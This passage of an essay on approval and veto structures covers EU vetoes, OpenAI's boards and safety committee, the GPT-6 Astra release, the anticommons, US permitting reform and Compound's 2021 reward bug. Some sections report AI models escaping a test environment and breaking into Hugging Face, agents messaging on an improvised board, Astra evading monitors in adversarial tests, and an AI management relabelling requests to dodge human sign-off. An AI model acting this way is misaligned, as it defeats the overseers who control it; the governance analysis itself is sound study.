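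Requiring a written reason for each refusal might help a little, although the lawyer would presumably cite the product's risks and leave out the budget. A more useful test is whether meeting the demand would change the action under review or its risks. A lawyer who refuses to sign until the agents fix a privacy flaw is doing the job the company appointed them to do, but one who refuses until the legal department gets another $80,000 is not, because the payment wouldn't change the product's risks.

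Each additional round of approval also gives a veto holder another chance to bargain. Ukraine's membership requires so many unanimous decisions that a government can give way on one and ask for something else at the next. If the accounting company split a product release into six stages and required all five signatures at each, the lawyer would have six chances to bargain. If the five signers instead approved the whole plan once, the lawyer would have one chance, and would get another only if the agents departed from the plan.

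When authority expires unless renewed, drift doesn't continue by default, but each approver gains leverage. Suppose a week without advertising costs the company $100,000, a week without billing costs $2 million, and one document covers both permissions, which expire on the same day. Any approver can then threaten a loss of $2.1 million a week over a disagreement about advertising. If the company renews the two separately, that disagreement puts only $100,000 a week at risk. The company could also let billing continue for a few weeks under the last approved limits if three of the five approvers agree, and keep strict expiry for activities that cost little to stop.

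Workarounds reduce an approver's leverage, and in an AI-run organization they can also remove the protection that human sign-off provides. The Commission can sometimes avoid a veto by choosing which part of the treaties a proposal falls under. An AI management that drafts its own requests would have similar discretion. It might describe a change to the agents' instructions as routine maintenance, which needs no signatures, or present a new product as an update to an old one. Someone outside the AI management should therefore decide which rule applies to a request and have the authority to send borderline cases to the approvers.

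The company also has to decide who can remove an approver. Hungary's vetoes probably kept their value for so long because the other governments could not take them away. If the chief executive can replace the lawyer in an afternoon, the lawyer cannot extort much, but also cannot stop the chief executive from giving the agents a fraudulent order. Making the lawyer impossible to replace strengthens both the safeguard and the lawyer's bargaining position. As a compromise, the company's outside shareholders could vote to remove an approver, with the removal applying only to requests made after the vote. The lawyer could then hold up a product once but not every year, and the chief executive could not use a dismissal to push through something the lawyer had already refused.

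## When several approvers count as one: OpenAI's two boards and its safety committee

Each EU government answers to its own voters, so each of the 27 vetoes can be a separate obstacle. But approvers inside one company may all want much the same thing, and sometimes they are the same people signing under different titles. Tsebelis's absorption rule excludes any veto player who would accept everything the others accept. Merkel (2003), in *Institutions and reform policy*, gives the standard example of two chambers of parliament with identical party majorities, which count as one veto player.

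At the accounting company, approvers who prefer advertising budgets of 5 and 8 million dollars absorb a third who prefers 6, whatever the current budget is. An approver prefers a proposed budget to the current one if their ideal budget is on the proposal's side of the midpoint between them. If 5 and 8 are both on that side, 6 is too, because it lies between them.

Absorption is less likely when approvers care about more than one issue. Suppose they also decide how long to test each new product. The approvers who want budgets of 5 and 8 both want two weeks of testing, while the third wants a budget of 6 and ten weeks. On a plot of budget against testing time, the third approver is far from the line between the other two, and can block packages that both of them like.

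Whether a committee is absorbed by a body that shares its members can depend on the voting rule. If all five of the company's approvers must sign, a safety committee made up of three of them adds nothing, because its members have already signed. If only three of the five must sign, the committee can matter. The chief executive, the lawyer and one committee member could approve a product, and the other two committee members could then outvote their colleague and stop it.

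### Counting vetoes in Germany

Researchers can apply the absorption rule only if they know what each veto player wants. Merkel uses the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, where the state governments vote, to show how hard this is. When the parties in the federal coalition also control the Bundesrat, it is absorbed, and those parties are the only veto players. When the opposition controls it, the Bundesrat counts as an additional veto player.

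The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 began with 35 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, a bare majority. It lost that majority in February 1999, but the opposition did not reach 35 votes until April 2002. Between those dates, about 20 votes belonged to states whose coalitions did not fit either federal camp. The parties governing those states had agreed to abstain whenever they disagreed, and an abstention had the same effect as a no vote. State premiers also sometimes put their state's interests ahead of their party's.

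For three years, then, researchers could not tell from party labels whether the Bundesrat was a separate veto player. The answer also depended on the bill, because only about 55 percent of laws needed the Bundesrat's consent, and governments learned to split bills so that less of each one needed it. Merkel concludes that researchers have to examine each case. But if researchers infer the states' preferences from their votes, their reasoning is circular, as Ganghof warned.

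### Eleven people and three bodies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar structure with far fewer people. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This type of company has a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Up to four bodies might have to agree before OpenAI releases a new AI model: the Group's management, the Group's board, the Foundation's board, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

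The same names recur in the table. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy project critical of OpenAI's restructuring, lists ten Foundation directors. The table combines that list with OpenAI's announcements about the committee and the newest director, Paul Christiano.

| Person | Group board | Foundation board | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (chief executive) | member | member | – |
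| Bret Taylor | chair | chair | – |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince | members | members | – |
| Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | members | members | members |
| Zico Kolter | observer, no vote | member | chair |
| Paul Christiano | observer, no vote | member | member |
| Voting members | 9 | 11 | 5 |

In practice, the two boards are close to a single veto player, because all nine Group directors are also Foundation directors. If both boards decide by simple majority, everyone attends, and each person votes the same way on both, any proposal with six votes on the Group board has the six it needs on the Foundation board. The Foundation board can block something the Group board wants only if the Group board splits 5–4 and both Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation board, side with the minority.

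The committee has more room to differ. If it too decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need only one of the other three members to stop a release. The Group board could favour the release by eight votes to one and still be overruled if the one dissenter is on the committee.

Christiano's arrival in September 2026 therefore mattered, because the committee previously had four members and Kolter needed two of the three Group directors for a majority. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and later advised the US government on testing AI models, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His published views also differ noticeably from a typical director's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4 percent within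 a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. If he votes accordingly, the other members are unlikely to absorb him, meaning that their approval would not guarantee his.

### What the committee may do

The committee had no veto when the board created it in May 2024. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Altman and five technical staff (OpenAI, 2024). That September it became an independent committee under Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave it authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

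The safety committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its new corporate structure. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the Foundation and that a contract would give it "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand changes to a model, or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When directors decide safety questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

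The chair cannot sit on the Group's board, but can attend all its meetings and gets the same information as its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments, including a promise that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the Group's board. Christiano brings the number of such directors to two. California's text calls for "at least one current" director besides the chair to serve only the Foundation, which someone could read as a promise to move an existing director off the Group's board.

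If a release needs the committee's approval, a committee that is divided or short of time blocks it by doing nothing, but if the committee has to order a halt, doing nothing lets the release go ahead. California's agreement describes the committee's power both ways, and OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle which one applies. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the approval right extends.

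For some time it was also not publicly known whether the committee had ever used its powers. Kolter declined to say in November 2025, citing the confidentiality of the committee's work (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He answered under oath in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and had held up releases on many other occasions by requesting more data. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

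This is the best public evidence that the others do not fully absorb the committee, because at least twice the committee wanted a later release than management had planned. The evidence is still weak, because Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or what changed during them, and management may not object to a short delay because it matters little to them.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

This arrangement faced a much harder test a few months later, with the model GPT-6 Astra. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not one of the models that escaped, but OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks.

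On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities. It slowed development until it had suitable safeguards, and voluntarily told the White House (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). On 28 August it restarted a large training run it had held back. Four days later the company confirmed the critical rating, its first for any model, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rating means Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and released the model on 3 September.

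OpenAI attributed these decisions to "we" and mentioned neither board nor the committee in *Path to Astra* or in its release-day *Safety overview* (2026). Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous abilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. The safety committee had final authority over releases such as Astra's, according to a TechCrunch report that Сизов (2026) retold in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. The report added that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents.

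The committee may have reviewed Astra thoroughly and agreed with management. It may have set conditions that account for part of August's delay, or it may have done very little. The public record is consistent with all three. The two delays in Kolter's testimony do not show which is true, because he testified in May, before that delay.

A separate approver might have disagreed on at least two questions. One was whether Astra was safe to release. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors in adversarial tests. It also reported that Astra was better aligned and had stronger protections, and it concluded that the release was safe. Another question was whether the standard was adequate. OpenAI had last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and the framework had no safeguards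 for critical models because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain argues that the company therefore improvised Astra's safeguards. A committee that can halt a release regardless of the thresholds is most useful when safeguards have not been set in advance.

No outside body had a veto. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the US government had looked at Astra and asked for no changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that the review was voluntary and that OpenAI did not need the government's approval.

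### The board that could not make its decision stick

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used a board's greatest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned five days later after employees protested (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

The directors' reasons came out in testimony at the 2026 trial. Helen Toner, a director at the time, described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and fellow director, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later said he regretted his part in the dismissal (Click2Houston, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, 2026). Altman testified that the dismissal had felt like an incredible betrayal.

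David Schizer, a governance expert who testified for Musk's side, said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that dismissal is appropriate if the chief executive is not advancing the mission (Piedmont Exedra). But OpenAI's directors could not make employees stay and work for a successor. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and wanted to protect that investment. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to set up an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left (California Insider, *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*). If enough employees had accepted, the board would have controlled a company with few staff.

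As with Tuberville's hold on military promotions, what the board could achieve depended on how hard it was to bypass. In 2023 bypassing it was easy because Altman and his staff had somewhere else to go. A halt to a release is easier to enforce than a dismissal, because employees only have to wait. A halt of a few weeks would probably hold, but if it lasted a year while competitors released similar models, employees might again threaten to leave.

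The episode also changed who the approvers are. Toner and Sutskever are no longer directors, and Altman sits on both boards. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to him. If that is right, the two boards' positions are close to management's as well as to each other's, and only the committee could be a second veto player.

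### Signs of a separate approver

Outsiders can't observe which policies OpenAI's directors prefer, so they have to judge the directors' independence from indirect evidence, such as how they are appointed. The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and can also remove them, but nine of its eleven members sit on both boards and would be voting on their own seats. The safety committee's powers come from a resolution that the Foundation's board passed in 2024. The board must notify California's attorney general before it makes material changes to those powers, but the agreement does not guarantee Kolter the chair. The nine shared directors, who are a majority of the Foundation's board, could therefore probably replace a chair who halted too many releases.

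Money is another possible source of dependence. In October 2025 the Foundation owned 26 percent of the Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion, so a delay that hurts the business also hurts the Foundation. Not For Private Gain found commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the ten directors it listed. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Vélez and Vince run banks that are OpenAI customers. D'Angelo is the only committee member among the six.

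The committee also needs staff to do its work. The Group must supply whatever staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. This right is strong on paper, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the Group, which would leave the work to part-time directors. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

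Two approvers who rely on the same briefing can also miss the same danger. The committee learns about a model's safety mainly from briefings by company leaders, who choose what to report and can pass on only what they know. Before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI team had noticed AI agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board as early as May 2026 but had not understood its significance. In late June, staff connected suspicious activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation, but did not say whether the committee had heard about any of these warnings beforehand.

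Employees can be a second source of information if they feel safe speaking. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right, a committee that hears from staff only through management cannot find out what management overlooked.

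Past disagreements are the most direct evidence, but they are easy to misread. When the new structure took effect, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony about two formal delays is partial evidence against this view. But a long record without refusals would not have proved Weissman right, because managers who expect a refusal may fix a model before they submit it. A record of what management proposed, what the committee changed, and how much the change cost would be more informative. A committee could publish this a few months after each release without revealing much of commercial value.

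### The case for overlapping boards

OpenAI defends the overlap in *Our structure*, saying that the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board so that mission and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". A director who attends the Group's meetings knows which models are coming, what they cost and which managers to question. A separate board might meet four times a year, hear about a problem late and either let it pass or overreact. Two boards with different members could also bargain with each other over every decision, as EU governments do, whereas an absorbed veto player has no separate position to bargain from.

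Someone who serves on two bodies may also act differently on each, because a different job can change a person's views, as it does for Germany's constitutional judges on taxation. OpenAI's directors have less reason to change theirs, because on safety questions the agreements require both boards to consider only the mission. The nine people who sit on both boards therefore bring the same knowledge and instructions to each vote.

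Most of the benefits of overlap come from shared information, which does not require shared votes. Kolter and Christiano can attend the Group's board meetings as observers but vote only as members of the Foundation. The accounting company could similarly let its outside director observe every management meeting and read the agents' logs, with no bonus that depends on a product's release. It could add the head of security to the committee for expertise, but if most of the committee's members already sign as managers, the committee will rarely block anything management wants.

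## Too many permissions: Moscow's empty shops and American permitting

OpenAI's overlapping boards may leave it with too few independent approvers, whereas a shopkeeper in Moscow in the early 1990s had too many. Many shops stood empty while kiosks on the pavement in front of them were full of goods. Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, blamed the number of officials and organizations that could each forbid a shop's use.

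The Soviet state owned all land, and its agencies held overlapping rights over each building. Heller, a scholar of property law, identified thirteen government and quasi-government bodies with a say in how a commercial property could be used. Their rights mattered little under communism, when officials could rarely act alone. After communism collapsed, each body could refuse permission or demand payment for it. Kiosk owners avoided many of these claims because they did not need a building.

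Heller called such a property an anticommons, a resource that is underused because too many people can each forbid its use. In a commons, such as an open pasture, nobody can keep others out, so people tend to overuse it. The usual remedy is private ownership, but in a short essay with the same title, Heller warns that this can create so many owners that they block one another.

The explanation may not fit Moscow well. Sawers, in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, notes that street trade dominates retail in most poor countries, including many where rights to city property are not split among so many holders. A kiosk costs much less than a shop, which matters when small businesses cannot borrow, and a small trader can more easily escape taxes, bribes and organized crime. Nobody counted the empty shops. Sawers also objects that people call something an anticommons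 only after they have decided that it is underused, which makes the theory hard to disprove. These are good reasons to doubt that multiple vetoes explain most of what Heller saw, but they do not settle what multiple vetoes do where businesses can borrow and officials are honest.

### The price of a second permit

Buchanan and Yoon (2000) worked out the mathematics in *Symmetric Tragedies*. In their example, drivers need both a green permit and a red one to enter a village parking lot. One person sells the green permits and another sells the red ones, and each sets a price without consulting the other.

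In the simplest version, let $Q$ be the use of the lot, on a scale where free entry gives 1, and let $P$ be the total price of all the permits a driver needs. Higher prices keep drivers away, so

$$Q = 1-P.$$

If there are $n$ sellers, the seller who charges $p_i$ earns $p_i(1-P)$. This seller's best price is half of whatever the others' prices leave below 1:

$$p_i=\frac{1-\sum_{j\ne i}p_j}{2}.$$

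When everyone does this, each charges $1/(n+1)$. The total price is $n/(n+1)$, use is $1/(n+1)$, and the sellers together collect $n/(n+1)^2$.

| Permit sellers | Price of each permit | Total price | Use | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

As the number of sellers grows, parking gets more expensive and the sellers' combined earnings fall. Two sellers who each charge 0.33 earn 0.11 apiece. If both cut their price to 0.25, the lot would be fuller and each would earn 0.125. But if one kept the price at 0.25, the other could raise theirs to 0.375 and earn 0.14. A seller who raises the price bears only part of the loss, because each driver who stays away also doesn't buy the other seller's permit.

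A commons has the opposite problem, overuse. Suppose five people may each bring in as many cars as they like and none can exclude the others. They fill the lot to 0.83, and crowding reduces its total value to 0.14, exactly what five permit sellers collect from a nearly empty lot. One owner would choose 0.5 and get 0.25. The match is exact only when the relationship between price and use is a straight line. People may also behave worse in an anticommons than the symmetry implies. *From “Tragedy” to “Disaster”* (Vanneste, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2006) found more opportunism in experimental anticommons than in equivalent commons.

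Suppose the agents at the accounting company propose 100 small products a year, with values spread evenly between zero and $100,000. A lawyer who held the only veto and wanted as much as possible for the legal department would ask for $50,000 per product, and 50 products would go ahead. If all five approvers had vetoes and bargained this way, each would ask for about $16,700. Together they would ask for about $83,000 per product, and only 17 products would go ahead. Giving everyone a veto weakens the lawyer's bargaining position, as the power indices implied, but raises the total the company has to pay for each product.

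Approvers often ask for something other than money. The head of security may want another week of tests, and the outside director may want another report. These demands can be more wasteful than fees because nobody receives the time and work spent on them. Buchanan and Yoon make a similar point about officials who issue permits for housing or for a planned resort in Sardinia that needed the consent of several regional agencies. Such officials may have no interest in collecting fees, and the law may let them refuse only for good reason. Permit sellers could in principle agree on a lower joint price, but an official who cares only about wildlife has no reason to join such a deal. That official may also be right, and Buchanan and Yoon accept that environmental agencies have stopped some projects that would have done more harm than good.

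### Asking prices in an experiment

Real people also ask for more when every part is essential. Depoorter and Vanneste, in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together*, surveyed three hundred students. In the first test, each student imagined owning one of five parts, each with a market value of $50, and named a price for a buyer who wanted some or all of them. A separate group of 20 students answered each version of the question. On average, students asked for $64.60 when the buyer needed any two of the five parts and $100.10 when the buyer needed all five. At that higher price, the buyer would have had to pay about $500 for parts worth $250.

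Depoorter and Vanneste then told another group of students how much the buyer stood to gain. Over a wide range of amounts, each student asked for about a quarter of the gain, so five students together could ask for more than all of it. When the gain was $10,000, their prices totaled $12,300. When the project had only a one-in-ten chance of making any profit, students still based their prices on the best outcome, and the total came to about seven times the expected gain.

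These were opening demands in an imaginary sale, mostly without negotiation, and a buyer could have persuaded some sellers to accept less. The experiment is better evidence that independent owners overcharge than that their projects would collapse. It also suggests that the problem is worst for risky proposals, because five approvers who each picture the largest possible success may each ask for a share of money that will probably never be made.

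### Vetocracy and environmental review

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks the United States as a whole has this problem. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) he called the country a vetocracy, a system in which so many groups can block decisions that a majority cannot act. The idea draws on Tsebelis's veto players but adds courts and organized interests to the formal institutions. One of Fukuyama's examples is the port of Oakland, California, which began planning in the 1970s to deepen its harbour for larger ships. Several federal and state agencies had to approve the work, and opponents sued over one plan after another for disposing of the mud. The port did not get a final plan until 1994.

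Environmental permitting is a good test of the idea because its central law contains no veto. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the consequences before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency that has studied the harm properly may still approve the project. The Act also gives nobody an explicit right to sue.

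In 1971 a federal appeals court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, held that agencies had to follow the procedure strictly and that courts would make them do so. An opponent who persuades a judge that an agency overlooked something can have the approval set aside until the agency corrects the study. Agencies responded by studying more, and their impact statements grew to hundreds of pages. Congress also passed other laws that required separate permissions. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, if a project would pollute a state's water, the state can veto it outright by refusing to certify it.

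The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that fewer than 1 percent of environmental reviews required a full impact statement. But those statements cover many of the largest projects. The White House Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,276 statements completed between 2010 and 2018 and found that they took an average of four and a half years, with a median of three and a half. In a January 2025 update, the council reported a median of a little over two years for statements finished in 2024.

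Lawsuits can add more years. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied 387 environmental-review cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the permit and the end of the case. Agencies won about 80 percent of the time, so most challengers could delay a decision but not overturn it. As with Tuberville's hold, delay alone can be effective, since it can end a project whose investors cannot wait.

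### *Seven County* and the reforms of 2023–2026

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Federal regulators had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found it inadequate, partly because it included too little about the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage.

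The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 29 May 2025, and all eight participating justices agreed on the result. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and how deeply. The agency did not have to analyse the effects of separate projects that it did not regulate, such as future oil wells. Courts need not overturn a project's approval because of a flawed statement unless the agency might have decided differently with a better one. Opponents kept the right to sue, but it became less valuable because they were less likely to win.

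Congress had already set deadlines in a 2023 law, which gave agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and generally limited its main text to 150 pages. In 2025 Congress let developers pay 125 percent of a review's expected cost to have it finished faster, within a year for a full statement. The Trump administration withdrew the government-wide regulations on environmental review, and the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures under which some energy projects could get an impact statement in about 28 days.

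A broader law followed in December 2026. Senators from both parties had announced an agreement on 30 September on projects that faced "yearslong delays", as ABC News' *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill* (2026) put it. Groetzinger's *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands* (2026) reports that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. President Trump signed it two days later, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*.

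The Act covers pipelines, mines and power lines as well as wind and solar farms. More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker run by a public-lands advocacy group, describes the Act as making permits harder to challenge in court. Environmental and tribal groups opposed the Act, while unions and the clean energy industry supported it. Gearino and Lavelle (2026), in *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*, report that advocates of fossil fuels and of clean energy found common ground. Both groups wanted to build things and had faced the same delays.

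Fukuyama's diagnosis needs some adjustment because the Senate, which he regards as full of veto points, voted to weaken another set of them. The measure got two more votes than it takes to end a filibuster. It is too early to know how much time the new law will save.

### Too many vetoes or too few staff

Many researchers doubt that lawsuits and overlapping permissions cause most of the delay. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) examined about 41,000 environmental decisions by the US Forest Service between 2004 and 2020 and found that simpler kinds of review often did not produce faster decisions. Reviews stalled because offices lacked staff and money, specialists left, or companies were slow to provide information. If they are right, abolishing a permission would save less time than hiring people to process it.

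The two explanations partly overlap. An agency that expects a lawsuit writes a longer study, which needs more hydrologists. An understaffed agency also makes more mistakes that opponents can challenge in court. The recent fall in completion times doesn't show which matters more, because Congress gave agencies about a billion dollars for reviews in 2022 and imposed its deadlines only a year later. The results of the 2025 changes will also be hard to interpret, since the government loosened its rules while cutting its workforce.

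My own division of blame would be arbitrary, but the two causes call for different tests, and an organization can run them.

The accounting company could record how long each request waits before an approver opens it, and how long the approvers then spend disagreeing. Adding approvers can lengthen the wait even when they all agree. If five approvers each have an 80 percent chance of answering within a week, independently of the others, all five will answer within a week only 33 percent of the time. The company could shorten the wait by removing approvers or by giving them more time to read.

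### Patents that stopped almost nobody

Biomedical research was expected to be a clear case of an anticommons. In 1998 Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in *Science* that universities and companies were patenting so many genes, research tools and basic findings that a scientist might need permission from dozens of owners to develop one drug.

In *View from the Bench*, Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005) asked academic scientists whether this had happened. Of 381 researchers, none had abandoned a project because of somebody else's patent, and only about 1 percent reported a delay of more than a month. Scientists had much more trouble getting physical materials, such as cell lines, from other laboratories, because they could ignore a patent but could not experiment on cells that a colleague refused to send. About 19 percent of their most recent requests for materials had gone unfulfilled.

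Researchers commonly ignored patents, and only about 5 percent regularly checked whether a patent covered what they were using. In earlier interviews, Walsh, Arora and Cohen (2003) found that firms and universities also bought licences, invented alternatives, used public databases or challenged doubtful patents. Patent owners seldom sued university scientists, who had little money and whose infringement was hard to detect. The survey could not count projects that researchers never proposed because patents deterred them, and it covered academics better than companies. Still, it is strong evidence that a lot of work can go ahead even when many people hold a veto on paper.

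This is less reassuring for AI oversight. Biomedical research continued partly because scientists went ahead without permission, but an AI system that does the same defeats the purpose of sign-off. If the accounting company's agents obey their rules strictly, the company may face the full delay from every redundant signature, including some that human employees would quietly have skipped.

### How sign-offs pile up

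Few organizations would start out requiring five approvers for every product. The accounting company might begin with only the chief executive's signature. After the agents pay a fraudulent invoice, it adds the head of finance, and after a data leak, the head of security. It adds the lawyer after a lawsuit and the outside director after a newspaper story about cancelled subscriptions. Each addition responds to a real failure and would be hard to argue against at the time.

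In Buchanan and Yoon's model, each added approver also appears to do less harm than the last. With one approver, 50 of the 100 products go ahead. A second reduces the number to 33, a third to 25, a fourth to 20 and a fifth to 17. Removing any one of the five would let only three more products go ahead, so a manager who proposes it can offer little benefit in return for the risk. Removing four together would let 33 more go ahead.

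Whoever proposes removing the lawyer's signature takes a risk, because people will remember who suggested it if a product later breaks the law. The harm from keeping the signature is spread among customers who never see the missing products and employees who wait a few more days. The lawyer may also value the signature for the influence it brings, and can veto its removal because the company treats a change to the agents' instructions as a reserved action.

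*Too many cooks spoil the broth* (McCarter, Kopelman and colleagues, 2021) describes how an anticommons can emerge inside an organization from the bottom up, through people's behaviour rather than a formal allocation of rights. For example, a security team that once asked to see a release may come to expect to see every release, and a year later the agents may treat its reply as compulsory.

The company could give each new sign-off requirement an expiry date, perhaps two years away, so that somebody has to argue for keeping it. A record of what each approver had refused or changed, like the one OpenAI's safety committee could publish, would help with that decision. But a chief executive who disliked the lawyer's scrutiny could wait for the requirement to expire. Letting any two of the five approvers renew a requirement would make that harder, but it would also keep some signatures that the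 other three consider useless.

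## A correction that had to wait: the Compound software error of 2021

Approvers can be slow even when they all want the same correction. In September 2021 Compound, an automated lending service, began overpaying some users. A developer had a fix ready within hours, but Compound's rules delayed any change by a week, and the error lasted nine days.

Compound runs on smart contracts, programs on the Ethereum blockchain that move money automatically. Customers deposit cryptocurrency to earn interest, and other customers borrow it. In October 2021 deposits were $18.5 billion and loans were $7.5 billion, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). A company called Compound Labs built the service, but by then holders of a token called COMP controlled it, voting in proportion to their holdings. Compound also gave COMP to customers as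 a reward for lending and borrowing.

OpenZeppelin's *Compound TUSD Integration Issue Retrospective* describes how the rules could change. A proposal went through a two-day review and then a three-day vote. If it passed, it waited two more days so that customers who disliked it could withdraw their money. An April proposal by Compound (2021) had lengthened the review to two days to give developers time to look for errors.

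### Nine days

On 29 September an update called Proposal 62 took effect. It let Compound set different rewards for lenders and borrowers, because equal rewards had in effect paid people to borrow some currencies. In *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, the developer Tyler Loewen thanked several colleagues and Compound Labs for their help and wrote that the code had run on a test network for nearly a month without problems. Token holders approved the proposal by 729,781 votes to none.

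The update contained an error that, from about 22:20 UTC, let some customers claim rewards they had not earned, according to Rekt's *Overcompensated*. Just over three hours later, somebody claimed 91,000 COMP, worth $27 million, for a fee of $154.77, according to FXStreet's *DeFi Money Market Compound Overpays Millions in COMP Rewards in Possible Exploit* (2021). Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, wrote that "there are no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution".

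Compound had an emergency stop, a "pause guardian" that could immediately suspend functions such as borrowing without a vote (OpenZeppelin, 2019). But it could not suspend reward payments, presumably because nobody expected them to be dangerous.

Within hours, a developer submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched off all rewards. It passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221. Some outside programs collected COMP automatically as part of other transactions, and those transactions would have failed with rewards off. Tally, a newsletter on this kind of governance, reported that some opponents cared more about keeping such services running than about the money still at risk. The proposer came to a similar view and cancelled the proposal on 6 October, after the vote. Proposal 64 fixed the error without breaking the outside programs. It passed unopposed and took effect on 8 October.

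About 490,000 COMP, worth roughly $150 million, had been at risk. Compound Digest's figures imply that users wrongly claimed about 363,000 of these. The other 130,000 never left the contract. By 14 October users had returned 163,000 and still held about 200,000, worth a little over $60 million. Leshner had first threatened recipients with legal action, then politely asked them to return the tokens, which Tally thought had worked better.

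Most of the damage happened early. Users had already claimed 354,000 COMP by 3 October, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M Bug Fixed but Two-Day Wait Remains*, so cancelling Proposal 63 three days later probably added little to the loss. However, the wait increased the sum at risk. Observers first put the maximum loss at 280,000 COMP, the amount in the faulty contract, but more COMP flowed into it from a reserve while the voters waited.

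### How far the comparison goes

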